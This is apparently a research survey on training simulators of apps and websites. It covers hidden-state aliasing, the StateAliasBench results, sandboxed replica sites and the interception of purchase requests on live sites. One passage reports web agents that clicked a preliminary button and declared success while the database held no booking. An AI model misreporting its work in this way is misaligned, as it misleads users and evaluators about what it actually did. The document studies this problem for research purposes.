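Suppose two users of the same storage service click "Delete" beside identical contracts, and a dialog opens. One confirms the deletion and the other cancels. Both then go to the empty search page, which looks the same, and type the contract's name. The first user gets "No results" and the second gets the contract.

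*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) calls this problem state aliasing (GUI stands for graphical user interface). The same action on the same visible page can lead to different correct next pages because of hidden state, which is information that affects what happens next but doesn't appear on the current page. Reinforcement learning researchers were already discussing this idea as "perceptual aliasing" in the early 1990s.

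Call the two histories *A* and *B*. Both end on page *s*, and both continue with action *a*. Let *P*_A and *P*_B be the true probabilities of the next page after each history. State aliasing means that

$$s_A = s_B \quad\text{but}\quad P_A(\,\cdot \mid a) \neq P_B(\,\cdot \mid a).$$

A simulator that receives only the page and the action has to give one prediction, *q*(· | *s*, *a*), for both histories. If *A* and *B* make up shares *π*_A and *π*_B of the cases, the best possible compromise still has an average extra loss of

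$$\min_q\left[\pi_A D(P_A \,\|\, q) + \pi_B D(P_B \,\|\, q)\right] = \mathrm{JS}_\pi(P_A, P_B) > 0.$$

*D* is the extra loss from predicting *q* when the true distribution is *P*. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two true distributions are. A bigger model or more data of the same kind can't reduce this loss, because the input lacks the necessary information.

If half of the users confirm the deletion, the best *q* gives each result a probability of 50%, and the extra loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If only one user in a hundred confirms, the best *q* lists the contract 99% of the time. The average extra loss is then only 0.056, so training hardly penalises the error, but the simulator is wrong in almost every session where the user deleted the contract.

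Some current simulators have this limitation, including Ding and colleagues' website simulator. In *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, Koh, Han and colleagues (2026) cut recorded phone sessions into single steps to train gWorld, which predicts the next screen from the current one. WebWorld and *Qwen-AgentWorld* receive the whole session so far, so they could in principle infer whether the agent confirmed the deletion.

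Even a complete history has gaps, however. It may show that the agent deleted a contract, but it rarely shows the balance on a customer's card. When the Qwen team scores simulated command-line sessions, it requires an exact match for the contents of a file that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but only plausible contents for an older file that the session never displayed. By that standard, a simulator should treat the contract as deleted, but it can only estimate how likely the bank is to decline the card.

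### Matched pairs in Android apps

*The GUI Is Not the State* introduces StateAliasBench, a test made of 800 matched pairs of sessions in real Android apps. The two sessions in a pair create different hidden states, reach the same screen and then take the same action. The researchers wrote 25 templates for these pairs, covering four kinds of hidden state with 200 pairs each.

| Hidden state | Templates | Example of a pair | Shared action |
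|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a file exists, and where | 9 | One session confirms a deletion, the other cancels it | Search for the file |
| Clipboard | 5 | Each session copies a different text | Paste into a blank note |
| Order of a list | 5 | Each session queues the same songs in a different order | Open the queue |
| Timer | 6 | One session leaves a timer running, the other pauses it | Wait, then open the notifications |

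Five of the file templates, with 93 pairs in total, depend on whether a session deleted a particular file. In one of these templates, one session deletes the target file and keeps a decoy, while the other keeps the target and deletes the decoy. A simulator that reports "no results" after any deletion would fail that template's pairs.

The researchers took the correct answers from the apps' own data where they could, and never from the screenshots that the simulators receive. They also confirmed that the complete request to the simulator was identical for both members of each of the 800 pairs. To rule out chance differences between sessions, they replayed one pair from each template three times. All 150 replayed sessions gave the expected result.

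They tested two simulators, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, which both write the next phone screen as HTML. A pair counted as correct only if the simulator got both members right. Each cell below gives Code2World's result first, then gWorld's.

| Hidden state | Screen and action only | With raw history | With recovered state | With true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 0% / 0% | 2% / 14% | 80% / 84% | 85% / 93% |
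| Clipboard | 0% / 0% | 51% / 46% | 85% / 84% | 100% / 98% |
| Order | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.5% | 71.5% / 68% | 84% / 84.5% |
| Timer | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 81% / 86.5% | 95% / 100% |
| Average | 0% / 0% | 13.25% / 15.38% | 79.38% / 80.63% | 91% / 93.88% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the design. The published settings switch off random sampling, so identical requests should produce identical pages, and one page can't be right for both members of a pair. With sampling, a simulator that returned "no results" with probability *r* would get both members of a deletion pair right with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most 25%. The column demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it arises in ordinary use.

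### Why raw history helped so little

Giving the simulators the full history removes the theoretical obstacle, but it helped much only with the clipboard, where the simulator has to find the copied text and repeat it. For files, it lowered Code2World's share of correct individual predictions from 29% to 12%. This is probably because neither simulator normally receives more than one screen, and the researchers left both unchanged. The result is a poor guide to how simulators trained on whole sessions would perform.

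Qwen-AgentWorld is trained that way and does much better on a related test. The test uses steps whose correct response depends on something an earlier step changed or revealed, such as a database entry that the agent edited and later looks up. On websites, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model got 82.0% of these steps right, compared with 71.7% for the model it started from. Four leading models from other companies scored between 79.0% and 85.2%. But on Android, the same training lowered the score from 73.8% to 64.9%, so training on sessions doesn't reliably teach a simulator to keep track of changes. The test has no matched pairs, so a simulator can get some items right by assuming that nothing has changed, and the results don't separate deletions from other edits.

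### Recovering the hidden state

To recover the hidden state, the StateAliasBench researchers added a small model, based on Qwen3.5-2B, that reads the earlier screens and actions and fills in a short record. For a file, the record includes whether it exists at its original location and whether it exists at its destination. An instruction specifies which of the four kinds of state the model should look for. The researchers trained the model on 2,538 examples, 898 of them about files, and it recovered the exact state for both members of 84.88% of the pairs.

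A fixed, hand-written rule, not the simulator, works out the consequences of this record. It combines the record with the next action and produces an instruction for what the simulator should show. If the file is gone and the action is a search, for example, the rule specifies a screen with the words "No matches in Downloads". The recovered-state and true-state columns both depend on these rules. The researchers measured the rules' contribution for files and timers, using a separately trained recovery model for each kind of state. Code2World again comes first.

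| What the simulator received | Files | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| The recovered state as plain data | 1% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |
| The same, plus the consequence of the action | 4% / 14.5% | 0% / 0% |
| The same, plus a description of the screen | 26% / 40.5% | 0.5% / 22.5% |
| A request rewritten around the result | 78.5% / 85.5% | 84% / 88.5% |

A prediction must also show the right kind of screen to count as correct, but this requirement explains little of the final jump. Of the 829 individual predictions that became correct in the last step, 729 had previously shown the wrong outcome.

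The averages of 79.38% and 80.63% therefore show that a small model can recover hidden state from a session, and that a simulator can draw the right page once something else has worked out the result. They don't show that either simulator can infer from a file's deletion that a search for it will find nothing. Liu and colleagues saw a similar failure in EnvSimBench, their test with software tools. Given a command to complete a task that the prompt listed as "in progress", DeepSeek-V3.2 responded that the task was already complete. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's general knowledge of task managers overrode the data in the prompt.

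### A small gain for agents

The researchers also tried the recovered state on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. Before some steps, Code2World predicted the results of three candidate actions, and the agent chose one.

| Agent | No simulator | With Code2World | With Code2World and recovered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.03% | 58.62% | 60.34% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.38% | 44.83% | 47.41% |

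The gains in the last column are two more completed tasks for GPT-5.4 and three more for Qwen3-VL-8B. The Qwen agent lost none of the tasks it had completed before, so all three of its changed results were gains. But if the recovered state made no difference and each changed result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, this would happen one time in eight.

The three extra tasks are at least relevant, since they involve deleting a file, moving a file and saving a copy of a receipt. In the deletion task, the agent had to remove "q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3". The ordinary prediction showed a file with a similar name, and the agent kept scrolling until it ran out of steps. With the recovered state, the prediction left out the similar file, and the agent searched for the right one and deleted it. The recovered state helped before the deletion, so this example doesn't show that the simulator kept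 track of a deleted file.

### From phones to websites

StateAliasBench contains no websites or payments, but the basic argument still applies to websites because it depends only on information missing from the page. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which evaluates web agents on specially modelled sites, lists what information each site keeps and which pages show it. Every site has some information that is missing from some of its pages.

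The benchmark's file and clipboard tests don't establish how often hidden state misleads a web simulator. Many shops show the number of items in the basket at the top of every page, which reveals part of that state. Websites also change without the agent's involvement, as when a colleague restores a deleted contract or a warehouse cancels an order. The tests include no changes of this kind, and a record of the agent's own actions wouldn't reveal them.

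### What a useful recording contains

After a destructive action, the recording should continue and return to the pages the action affects. Agents given a task usually stop when it is done, so even a session that includes a real purchase may end at the confirmation page. A simulator trained on that session would have no example of the order appearing in the customer's order history.

Each recording also needs a matched run in which the agent does everything else the same but doesn't take the action. This guards against the problem that Xu and colleagues described, in which a simulator fits the data while ignoring the action. Here it would predict "No results" after any "Delete this file?" dialog. For the lamp and the contract (on a site with a trash folder), the two runs could look like this:

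| Step | Run with the action | Matched run |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog for the contract | Click "Confirm" | Click "Cancel" |
| Search for the contract | No results | The contract |
| Open the trash | The contract | Empty |
| Checkout for the lamp | Click "Place order" | Go back to the shop |
| Open the order history | A new order | No new order |
| Open the basket | Empty | The lamp |

A third run, in which the agent deletes a different file, would serve the same purpose as the benchmark's decoys. Without it, a simulator could learn that any deletion makes every later search return no results.

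These recordings help only if the training examples keep the history. Splitting them into single steps turns the two searches into the same input with two different answers, so the simulator learns only how often each answer occurs. Limits on session length, such as WebWorld's, are also a problem because each follow-up page lengthens the session.

Filters that remove steps with no visible change can do more damage to a multi-step history than to single transitions. If a filter removes a contract's deletion because the list on the screen didn't refresh, the contract later disappears from the search results with no recorded reason. It would be better to keep the step in the history, even if the simulator isn't trained to predict its result. The Qwen team already does this in its first training stage with many tool responses that only repeat the request.

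It is less clear how many different sites the recordings need to cover. When the researchers ran their state-recovery test on other apps, the small model identified the exact state in 79.75% of sessions, compared with 85.25% when the history had up to 32 extra actions. That suggests the variety of apps matters more than the length of the history. But separate models for each kind of state did about equally well on both tests (86.25% and 87.13%), so the drop may come partly from combining four skills in one small model.

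Both runs must start from the same situation, which is difficult on a live site once the first run has deleted the contract. The collector can upload an identical copy, but its date and place in the list may differ. The matched run for a purchase is easier because it costs nothing and can come first. In a sandboxed website, researchers can restore the starting point exactly and compare the database before and after the action. This comparison also reveals effects that no recorded page showed.

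## Recording destructive actions in sandboxed websites

A sandboxed website is a working site that researchers run themselves, with its own database and invented customers. An agent can place an order there without causing a real shipment, and the researchers can then restore the database and try a different action from the same page. Several groups built such sites in 2026, and some built hundreds, mostly using coding agents (language-model programs that write and run software). These sites were meant for training web agents, and many of the recordings from them would need changes before researchers could use them to train a simulator on events such as declined cards or deleted contracts.

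### Several runs from one checkout page

For the lamp order, the procedure goes like this:

1. Bring the browser to the checkout page. Save a copy of the site's database, along with the browser's cookies and anything typed into an open form.
2. Record the page, click "Place order" and record the page that loads.
3. Compare the database with the saved copy, row by row, and store the list of changed rows with the recording.
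4. Open the pages that those rows affect, such as the order history, the basket and the lamp's product page, and record them too.
5. Restore the saved copy and confirm that the checkout page looks the same as before.
6. Take a different action, such as going back to the shop, and record its effects in the same way.

The comparison comes before the visits to other pages because opening a page can write to the database, for example by updating a list of recently viewed products.

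Suppose the invented customer has $200 on a card and the lamp costs $48.

| | Saved copy | "Place order" | Restore, then go back to the shop | Restore, lower the balance to $20, then "Place order" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page shown | Checkout | Confirmation with an order number | The shop's front page | Checkout with a message that the bank declined the card |
| Orders | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Lamps in stock | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
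| Card balance | $200 | $152 | $200 | $20 |
| Items in the basket | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last run records a declined card, an outcome that collectors on live sites never reach. Editing one database row is enough to cause it. If the checkout page doesn't display the balance, the page before the click is identical to the one in the successful run. The simulator is then trained on the same page and click with two different results, both real behaviour of this shop.

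The list of changed rows also shows which clicks changed the server's data, which was hard to determine on live sites. WebOperator's label and traffic checks can only estimate this. Screenshots can be misleading too. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that filled in a form or clicked a preliminary button and declared success, while the database held an empty cart or no booking. Counting those sessions as purchases would repeat the mistake that Explorer's judge made with the Wi-Fi router.

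Existing sandboxes already do much of what is needed to record destructive actions. For tasks that change data, Awadallah and colleagues save the database before and after a session and compare the two with sqldiff, a tool that lists the rows that differ. The websites in *Mage-VL-Cowork* start every session with a database copied from a read-only original. But both groups work with whole sessions. If a session has twenty clicks and one new order, comparing the database at the start and end doesn't show which click placed the order. Training data for a simulator therefore requires comparing the database before and after each click.

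The 153 sites in *WebHarbor* (2026) reset quickly, taking 6.7 seconds each on average. At that speed, trying five actions from each of 1,000 checkout pages would need 5,000 resets, or a little over nine hours on one machine running them one at a time.

A restore can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had people check their automatic validators, which judged tasks correctly only 76% of the time. The most common cause of errors was a reset that did not preserve the random seeds used to fill the database. If the shop's products change between two runs, a difference between the resulting pages may not come from the click. Researchers can check for this by taking the same action twice from the same copy. Order numbers and times will probably differ, and researchers can fix or ignore those, but any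 other difference may mean the restore failed.

### Replicas of real sites

Microsoft built its sandboxed sites to cover the actions its gate blocks on live ones. The six sites, together called FaraEnvs, are an email service, a calendar, a media streaming service, a lodging marketplace, an appointment scheduler and a service for managing machine-learning experiments. Awadallah and colleagues first record people using the kind of service they want to copy. A coding agent turns the recordings into a specification, then writes the pages, the server, the database and a script that fills the database with data. The first version usually has buttons that do nothing and misses edge cases. People review it and send it back, typically three to five times, until it behaves like the service in the recordings.

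The data in these sites is unusually coherent. For example, the email site contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads, recurring colleagues and matching calendar invitations. This coherence is useful for recording deletions, because deleting a message from a long thread can affect several pages, while deleting one of three unrelated test messages affects almost nothing.

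A language model that can query the database and browse the site proposes the tasks. If a task is supposed to change data, a second model reads the list of changed rows and judges whether the agent made the intended change and no other. An agent that sends the right email but also deletes a colleague's message should therefore fail.

Chae and colleagues' sites are cheaper and need no human recordings. Their system, VeriEnv, gives GPT-5.2 screenshots of a website, and the model writes the code, the database and internal commands for checking results. The average site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60, including debugging and task generation. The paper reports 149 sites, but its error analysis counts 136. Of those, 39 failed, often because the coding agent had left out basic parts such as the script that starts the server. That leaves 97, the number of sites used for training.

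Four graduate students tested a sample of VeriEnv's sites. Login worked 95% of the time, sign-up 94%, filters 88% and search 81%, while forms and navigation always worked. The test did not include payments or deletions. VeriEnv's internal commands exclude payments as a safety measure, and Chae and colleagues advise other builders to limit how faithfully their sites reproduce sensitive workflows. They reasonably worry that people could train agents for account abuse and similar purposes. But builders who follow this advice leave out the pages that a simulator's crawled training data already lacks.

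*WebHarbor* is the largest set of replicas here, with 153 sites and 3,518 tasks. It took 57 contributors about five months to build. Copying all of Amazon would be impractical, so the team chooses the tasks first. Coding agents then build only the pages, products and stored data those tasks need, plus enough other content to avoid giving away the answers. Reviewers do every task and compare the replica with the original. Each site gets two or three rounds of review lasting one or two hours each, or roughly 300 to 900 hours for the whole set. In a pilot with 26 sites, half had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, and the coding agents often missed these problems.

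About 36% of WebHarbor's tasks (1,253) change stored data on a total of 141 sites, including 448 transactions and bookings on 95 sites. These numbers are approximate because a language model classified the tasks, but the range of sites is much wider than the three to five sandboxed sites that each existing simulator with sandbox data learned from. Finding an agent that can complete the tasks is also no longer much of an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of a 306-task test under the stricter of two automatic checks.

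REAL, an earlier set from 2025, has replicas of 11 websites and also stores the changes that agents make. According to *WebHarbor*, its sessions start with the user already signed in, so they can include purchases but not a login.

### Sites built from written rules

Other groups invent websites instead of copying them closely. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoWebWorld*, start from a finite state machine, which is a complete description of the situations a site can be in and of what each action does in each situation. A state *s* consists of the current page and a set of variables, such as the contents of the basket. Every action *a* has a precondition and an effect:

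$$s' = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the precondition of } a \text{ fails in } s,\\ s \text{ with the effect of } a \text{ applied} & \text{if it holds.}\end{cases}$$

For "Place order", the precondition might be that the basket isn't empty and the customer has entered an address. The effect would be a new order and an empty basket. Language models write the state machine and check it, and a coding agent turns it into pages. The 29 resulting sites run on mock data in the browser, so they have no server database to compare, but the state machine's variables can be compared instead.

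A program then searches the machine for sequences of actions that reach a goal, replays them in a browser and discards any that break. This produced 11,663 sessions, averaging 21.9 steps, at about four cents per session. Designing and building the sites cost $109, or less than $4 per site.

Wu and colleagues' search follows only actions whose preconditions hold, so a session never includes a click on "Place order" with an incomplete address. In principle, the same search could instead list every way an order can be refused. Each action also has exactly one result in each state, so a card can be declined only if the state machine has a variable for it.

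In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 sites for e-commerce, banking, healthcare and three other domains. Only marked events, such as adding an item to the cart, submitting an order or updating a profile, may write to a site's database. Scrolling, opening menus and typing into unsubmitted forms follow fixed rules and do not change it. For each marked event, the site's specification lists the conditions that must hold and the fields that the event may read or change.

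When an agent triggers a marked event, a generative model proposes a change to the site's data. A program accepts the proposal only if the conditions hold, the change stays within the permitted fields and the new data breaks none of the site's general rules. Otherwise the data stays the same and the program logs a rejected write. Of the writes that followed marked events, 2.8% broke a site rule, compared with 14.3% without this validation.

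The sites are also repaired before any training. In the first drafts, an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks, because a link was broken, a button was missing or two pages showed different prices for the same item. After about 18 minutes of automatic checking and repair per site, an agent could complete 94.8%.

These sites are close to ideal for counting state-changing actions, because the markers identify every click that can write to the database. But a model also generates the result of the click. The rules can prevent a sale of 13 lamps when there are 12 in stock, but they can't be used to check whether a real bank would have accepted the card. A simulator trained on these orders would learn to imitate another model's predictions, with the impossible ones filtered out.

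### Gains for agents

All five projects in the table trained web agents on their sandboxed sites, but none trained a simulator on the recordings. Gu et al. and Ding et al. did train simulators with sandbox data, though only from the older and much smaller sets of sites.

| Project | Sites | Starting point | Reported cost or effort | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaraEnvs | 6 | Recordings of people | 3 to 5 rounds of review per site | 71.8% on new tasks in these sites, compared with 18.8% for the older Fara-7B |
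| VeriEnv | 149 | Screenshots | $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site | From 7.9% to 13.9% on WebArena-Lite |
| WebHarbor | 153 | Real sites and lists of tasks | 2 or 3 rounds of review per site, 1 to 2 hours each | From 60.2% to 81.2% on WebVoyager |
| AutoWebWorld | 29 | State machines | Under $4 per site, $0.04 per session | From 5.6% to 27.4% on nine WebVoyager sites, with at most 15 steps |
| Sites with marked events | 500 | Short site descriptions | 18 minutes of checking per site | 58.7% on new invented sites, compared with 48.1% without validated writes |

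The results can't be ranked against each other, because the agents, tests and step limits differ. (VeriEnv's figures are for the smaller Qwen model. A Llama model improved from 3.0% to 12.7%.)

*WebHarbor* has the most informative comparison, between its own agent and OpenWebRL-4B, which practised on 704 live websites. Both agents started from the same partly trained model and were trained with the same method. The WebHarbor agent did better on live sites, scoring 81.2% to OpenWebRL-4B's 74.1% on WebVoyager and 70.4% to its 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. On WebArena, whose sites other researchers had built independently, the WebHarbor agent completed 28.8% of the tasks and OpenWebRL-4B completed 20.4%. The biggest gap there was on transactions, at 21.4 percentage points.

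This suggests that practising purchases in one sandbox helps an agent make purchases in another. But the result comes from a subset of 226 tasks, and WebArena's shop is also a sandbox, with no connection to a real bank.

The evidence from Fara1.5 is harder to interpret. Synthetic sites supply 12.8% of its training examples, or about 249,000 steps, many of which only look something up. None of the paper's main experiments trains the same model without these examples. Awadallah and colleagues suggest that the synthetic sites helped to raise the score on Online-Mind2Web from 34.1% for Fara-7B to 63.4% for Fara1.5-9B, but the underlying model, the agent that recorded the sessions and the checks on those sessions also changed. The 71.8% in the table doesn't isolate the sites' effect either, because it comes from the same six sites that the model trained on.

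In a smaller experiment that tested replicas separately, the researchers built copies of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, trained a model on sessions from the copies and tested it on the live sites. It completed 83.4% of the tasks, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. Some of the ten-point gain may come from the additional training rather than from knowledge of the four sites, but the model improved on all four.

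The live test could not include a purchase. Whenever an agent stopped to ask the user something, it received an automatic instruction to continue without crossing a critical point. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to navigate the real site from a replica, but not whether the replica behaves like a real shop after the agent clicks "Place order".

### Sandboxes can lose the failures too

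Recordings from a safe site can still be unbalanced. Awadallah and colleagues keep a session only if it passes checks for correctness, efficiency and proper behaviour at critical points. Chae and colleagues keep only sessions that satisfy the task's validation program, and Wu and colleagues keep only sessions that reach the goal. All three filter by outcome, so they exclude an order that ends with a declined card.

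The efficiency check looks for repeated and unnecessary actions, so it could remove even some orders that eventually succeed. For example, a customer whose first card fails has to click "Place order" again to try a second one.

The fix takes little extra work, since these groups have already recorded the failures. They would only need to keep two sets, one of successful sessions for the agent and one of all sessions for the simulator. Reinforcement learning in a sandbox already produces many failed sessions.

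Most failed sessions fail because the agent picks the wrong product, misreads a date or gives up, and the site never refuses an action. Keeping these sessions adds many abandoned baskets to the training data, which are useful but don't teach a simulator about refusals. To record refusals, somebody has to add expired cards, sold-out products and folders that the user can view but not change to the site, and then create tasks that run into them. A builder who starts from a list of tasks that agents should complete has little reason to do this.

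### The builder's guess

The most serious objection to sandboxed websites is that a simulator trained on a replica learns how the replica's builder thinks the real site works. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any outcome or group of outcomes. Then

$$d(\text{real site}, \text{simulator}) \le d(\text{real site}, \text{replica}) + d(\text{replica}, \text{simulator}).$$

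Recording more sessions in the replica reduces only the second term. Suppose that in a real shop, 80% of orders go through, 15% end with a declined card and 5% end with an out-of-stock notice. The replica's builder forgot about declined cards, so 95% of orders go through there. A simulator that imitates this replica perfectly is still off by 15 percentage points.

For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted test sites on which to study designs that trick users. They considered cloning sites such as Amazon and Yahoo, but found that cloning "often fails to preserve critical back-end functionality", even logging in, filtering and searching. They also expected the clones to take a lot of work to maintain, because they would have to work out how someone else had designed each site. So they wrote four sites of their own, called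 TrickyArena.

The newer projects avoid part of this difficulty by having a coding agent write a new server instead of salvaging the old one. VeriEnv's tests of login, filters and search show that the functions on Ersoy and colleagues' list now mostly work, although search fails one time in five. Chae and colleagues also argue that the gap between synthetic and real environments is much smaller for websites than for robots, provided the replica faithfully reproduces the site's functions and state changes. That condition is in doubt for payments. *WebHarbor* more cautiously describes its sites as imitations, and lists access restrictions, personalised pages and external dependencies, which would include a bank, among the things they can't fully capture.

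*ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between replicas and originals. The Shopify researchers built copies of three real online shops and had GPT-5 attempt matching tasks in each shop and its copy, three times each.

| Type of task | Real shops | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an exact product | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Long tasks with many steps | 60.4% | 55.6% |
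| Looking up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Looking up the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 72.4% |

The overall success rates are almost identical, but this is partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Policies are much easier to find in the copies, which have shorter policy pages. This matters for destructive actions because customers learn from the returns policy whether an order can be undone.

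GPT-5 also succeeded in one shop and failed in the other in 26.8% of the matched runs. Savadikar and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies are not exact replicas, but it may mostly be chance. If GPT-5 had a 72% chance of success on every task, two attempts in the same shop would have different outcomes about 40% of the time. The real rate for repeated attempts would be lower because tasks vary in difficulty. Without measuring that rate, we can't tell how much of the 26.8% comes from the copies being inexact.

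This comparison does not include the purchase. The shopping tasks end with a product in the cart, and the list of stages for building a shop includes a cart but no checkout. This omission is unfortunate because Shopify runs the checkouts of many shops and would be well placed to describe what a realistic one does.

After the click on "Place order", builders therefore have to rely on much weaker information. These are the parts they seem most likely to get wrong:

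| Part of the real site | What a builder can usually see | Likely mistake in the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Card checks | A form and perhaps an error message | The shop accepts every card number in the right format |
| Fraud screening | Almost nothing | The shop never holds or cancels a suspicious order |
| Emails | Only messages about orders the builder has placed | The shop sends no confirmation, or leaves out a link that the customer must click |
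| Cancellation rules | A policy page | Customers can cancel at any time, although the real shop stops allowing it once it packs the order |

Fraud screening is especially easy to miss when building a sandbox because the first page after the click can be correct without it. A real shop may show an order number and cancel the order an hour later. A builder who has placed a few ordinary orders will not have seen this, nor will a coding agent working from screenshots.

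When a replica of a website doesn't send emails, an action can look easier to undo than it is. If the replica stores a restaurant booking as one row in a database, deleting the row seems to restore everything. On the real website, the restaurant has already received a message and may have turned another guest away. A careful builder would route outgoing mail to a mailbox inside the sandbox and save that mailbox along with the database.

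Building more sites doesn't necessarily average out these mistakes. GPT-5.2 wrote all of VeriEnv's sites, so if it tends to leave out bank security checks, most of the shops will lack them. WebHarbor has many human reviewers, but a language model suggests many of its workflows from its knowledge of common web services. A simulator that starts from a similar language model may already have the same assumptions, and the recordings would then mainly reinforce them.

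A replica is useful even if its builder knows no more than the simulator did, because it runs as a program. The language models in EnvSimBench often missed some of a command's changes to the stored data, but a working replica of a shop makes all of them every time. After a purchase, the stock falls, the basket empties and the new order appears in the order history, and every page that shows this data reflects the change. Once the contract file is deleted from the database, a search no longer finds it.

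Replicas should therefore be good for training a simulator to predict the effects of an order or a deletion, as long as the builder wrote ordinary, working code. They are a poor source of data on how often a bank refuses a card or how a particular company handles a disputed cancellation.

Builders could reduce the damage by varying the rules they are unsure about. The specification behind each ShopGym shop is readable text, so researchers can edit it without visiting the original shop again. At about $60 per shop, ten versions that differ only in their cancellation rules would cost around $600, probably less if most of the code can be reused. If each version states its rule on the policy page, a simulator trained on all ten would predict cancellations better by using the stated rule than by assuming one. TrickyArena already offers similar variation, since researchers can switch its deceptive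 designs on or off through the web address. One of these designs adds a warranty to the cart without asking, so the same purchase can produce two different totals.

Varying how replica sites behave doesn't teach a simulator which behavior is most common on real sites. For example, if ten replica shops decline between 1% and 30% of cards, a simulator can learn that the rate differs from shop to shop, but the typical rate has to come from shops that take real payments.

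## Collecting destructive transitions from live sites

To learn what a real shop does after a click on "Place order", someone has to click the button there. With request interception, an agent fills in the real checkout page and clicks the button, and software in the browser stops the order before it reaches the shop. This makes the click fairly safe, but it also prevents the shop from sending the reply that a simulator needs to learn.

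### Blocking the final request

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, use interception to test web agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live platforms. The method works like this:

1. A person works through the task in a browser that records the pages, actions and network traffic.
2. The person marks the final request, which is the one that would commit the order or application. The mark consists of an address pattern, an HTTP method and the fields that the request must contain.
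3. An agent attempts the same task while a browser extension and a monitoring program watch its outgoing requests.
4. If a request matches the mark, the software saves its contents and blocks it. All other traffic goes through to the site.

In a check on all 153 tasks, the extension blocked every marked request in the human reference runs and never blocked ordinary navigation. But the people in those runs had no reason to stray from the expected route. An agent might use a "Buy now" button that sends a different request, which the extension would let through.

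Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the protection covers only the marked requests and doesn't make browsing safe in general. They therefore leave out tasks that blocking one request can't make safe, including uncontrolled changes to account settings and tasks with several irreversible steps in a row.

They also examined the 177,687 other requests in the agents' runs that used POST or another method for changing data. Tracking and advertising accounted for 57.1%, and another 41.5% were mostly technical checks and requests that only read data. Only 464 contained words such as "submit" or "payment", and inspection found that none of these had carried out an irreversible task. However, agents may register accounts during a task, which makes a lasting change to the site. Microsoft's gate for live runs would have blocked such registrations.

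With a complete list of what each request on a site does, a collector could block every order and deletion there without marking them task by task. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose such lists in *CELLMATE* as a defence against prompt injection. Their entry for Amazon, for example, identifies the POST request that places an order. They wrote a list for GitLab by hand, covering 51 project functions, and hope that site owners will publish their own. Any action missing from a list would remain unprotected.

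### The missing reply

An intercepted order gives a simulator the checkout page, the click and the submitted data, but not the page that would have followed. In the earlier filtering formula, *k* is zero for every outcome, as it is under a ban on payments.

After a collector blocks an order, the browser still shows a page, perhaps the unchanged checkout page or a network error. If the collector saves that as the next page, the dataset will contain real order buttons that appear to do nothing. This is worse than having no examples, because a simulator trained on the dataset would learn that orders never go through.

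The submitted data also shows which click would have placed the order, so a collector doesn't have to guess whether "Checkout" buys the lamp or only opens another form. But some details appear only on the page. Meng and colleagues found that Amazon's order request doesn't include the cart total, so collectors need to keep both the page and the request.

A blocked request is also weak evidence that the order would have succeeded. In one ClawBench run on DoorDash, an agent concluded that its order was correct, but the request lacked a required cart identifier. In another, on a cosmetics shop, a preliminary message with an empty address triggered the block while the agent was still filling in the form. Attaching a confirmation page to every blocked request would have falsely recorded both runs as purchases.

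Across eight models, agents triggered the block in only 111 of 1,224 attempts (9.1%), on 35 of the tasks. Many runs stopped at the final confirmation, and bot checks held up others. People were much faster, taking a median of 266 seconds per task, which costs $1.85 at an assumed wage of $25 an hour. Dividing the agents' average costs by their success rates gives about $2.64 per success for GLM-5, the cheapest on this measure, and $22.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful. Newer models would probably do better, but for a few hundred recordings it is simpler to have people do the tasks.

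### Where the page after could come from

| Source of the reply | Real | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| One real action, with the account owner's consent | The site, the bank and all later effects | Nothing, although the buyer may not want the goods |
| Test account on the live site | The site's reply and later pages | The account's owner, files and contacts |
| Payment provider's test mode | The payment form, the error messages and the shop software's response | The bank's decision and the money |
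| Site owner's staging copy | The site's own code and rules, perhaps in an older version | Customers, stock and payments |
| Hand-written reply | The page before and the submitted data | The whole page after |

Taking a real action on a live site is the only way to observe all of its effects, including an email from the shop or a cancellation an hour later. But it gives only one outcome per starting state. After a customer buys a lamp, nobody can return the shop to the same state and try a card that the bank will decline.

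*Weblica* (2026) describes a system that records a site's responses, including those to POST requests, and returns them when an agent later sends a matching request. When matching requests, it ignores details that change between visits, such as timestamps. This could let many agents practise the same purchase, but someone has to make a real purchase first. Because the matching is loose, an agent that ordered two lamps could also receive the confirmation for one.

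A test account is the best source for the contract example. A researcher can upload a contract with invented contents to a real storage service, delete it, search for it and look in the trash. The team can also send invented messages between two accounts it owns.

Responses from real services also expose mistakes in replicas. *ClawsBench* (2026), a different project from ClawBench, compares imitations of Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and two other services with responses captured from real accounts. Through this comparison, the developers found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug. They also documented 65 quirks of the real services. The comparison covered responses to programs, not web pages, but people who build replica pages probably miss similar details. A test account doesn't help much with buying the lamp, however, because the shop still charges a real card.

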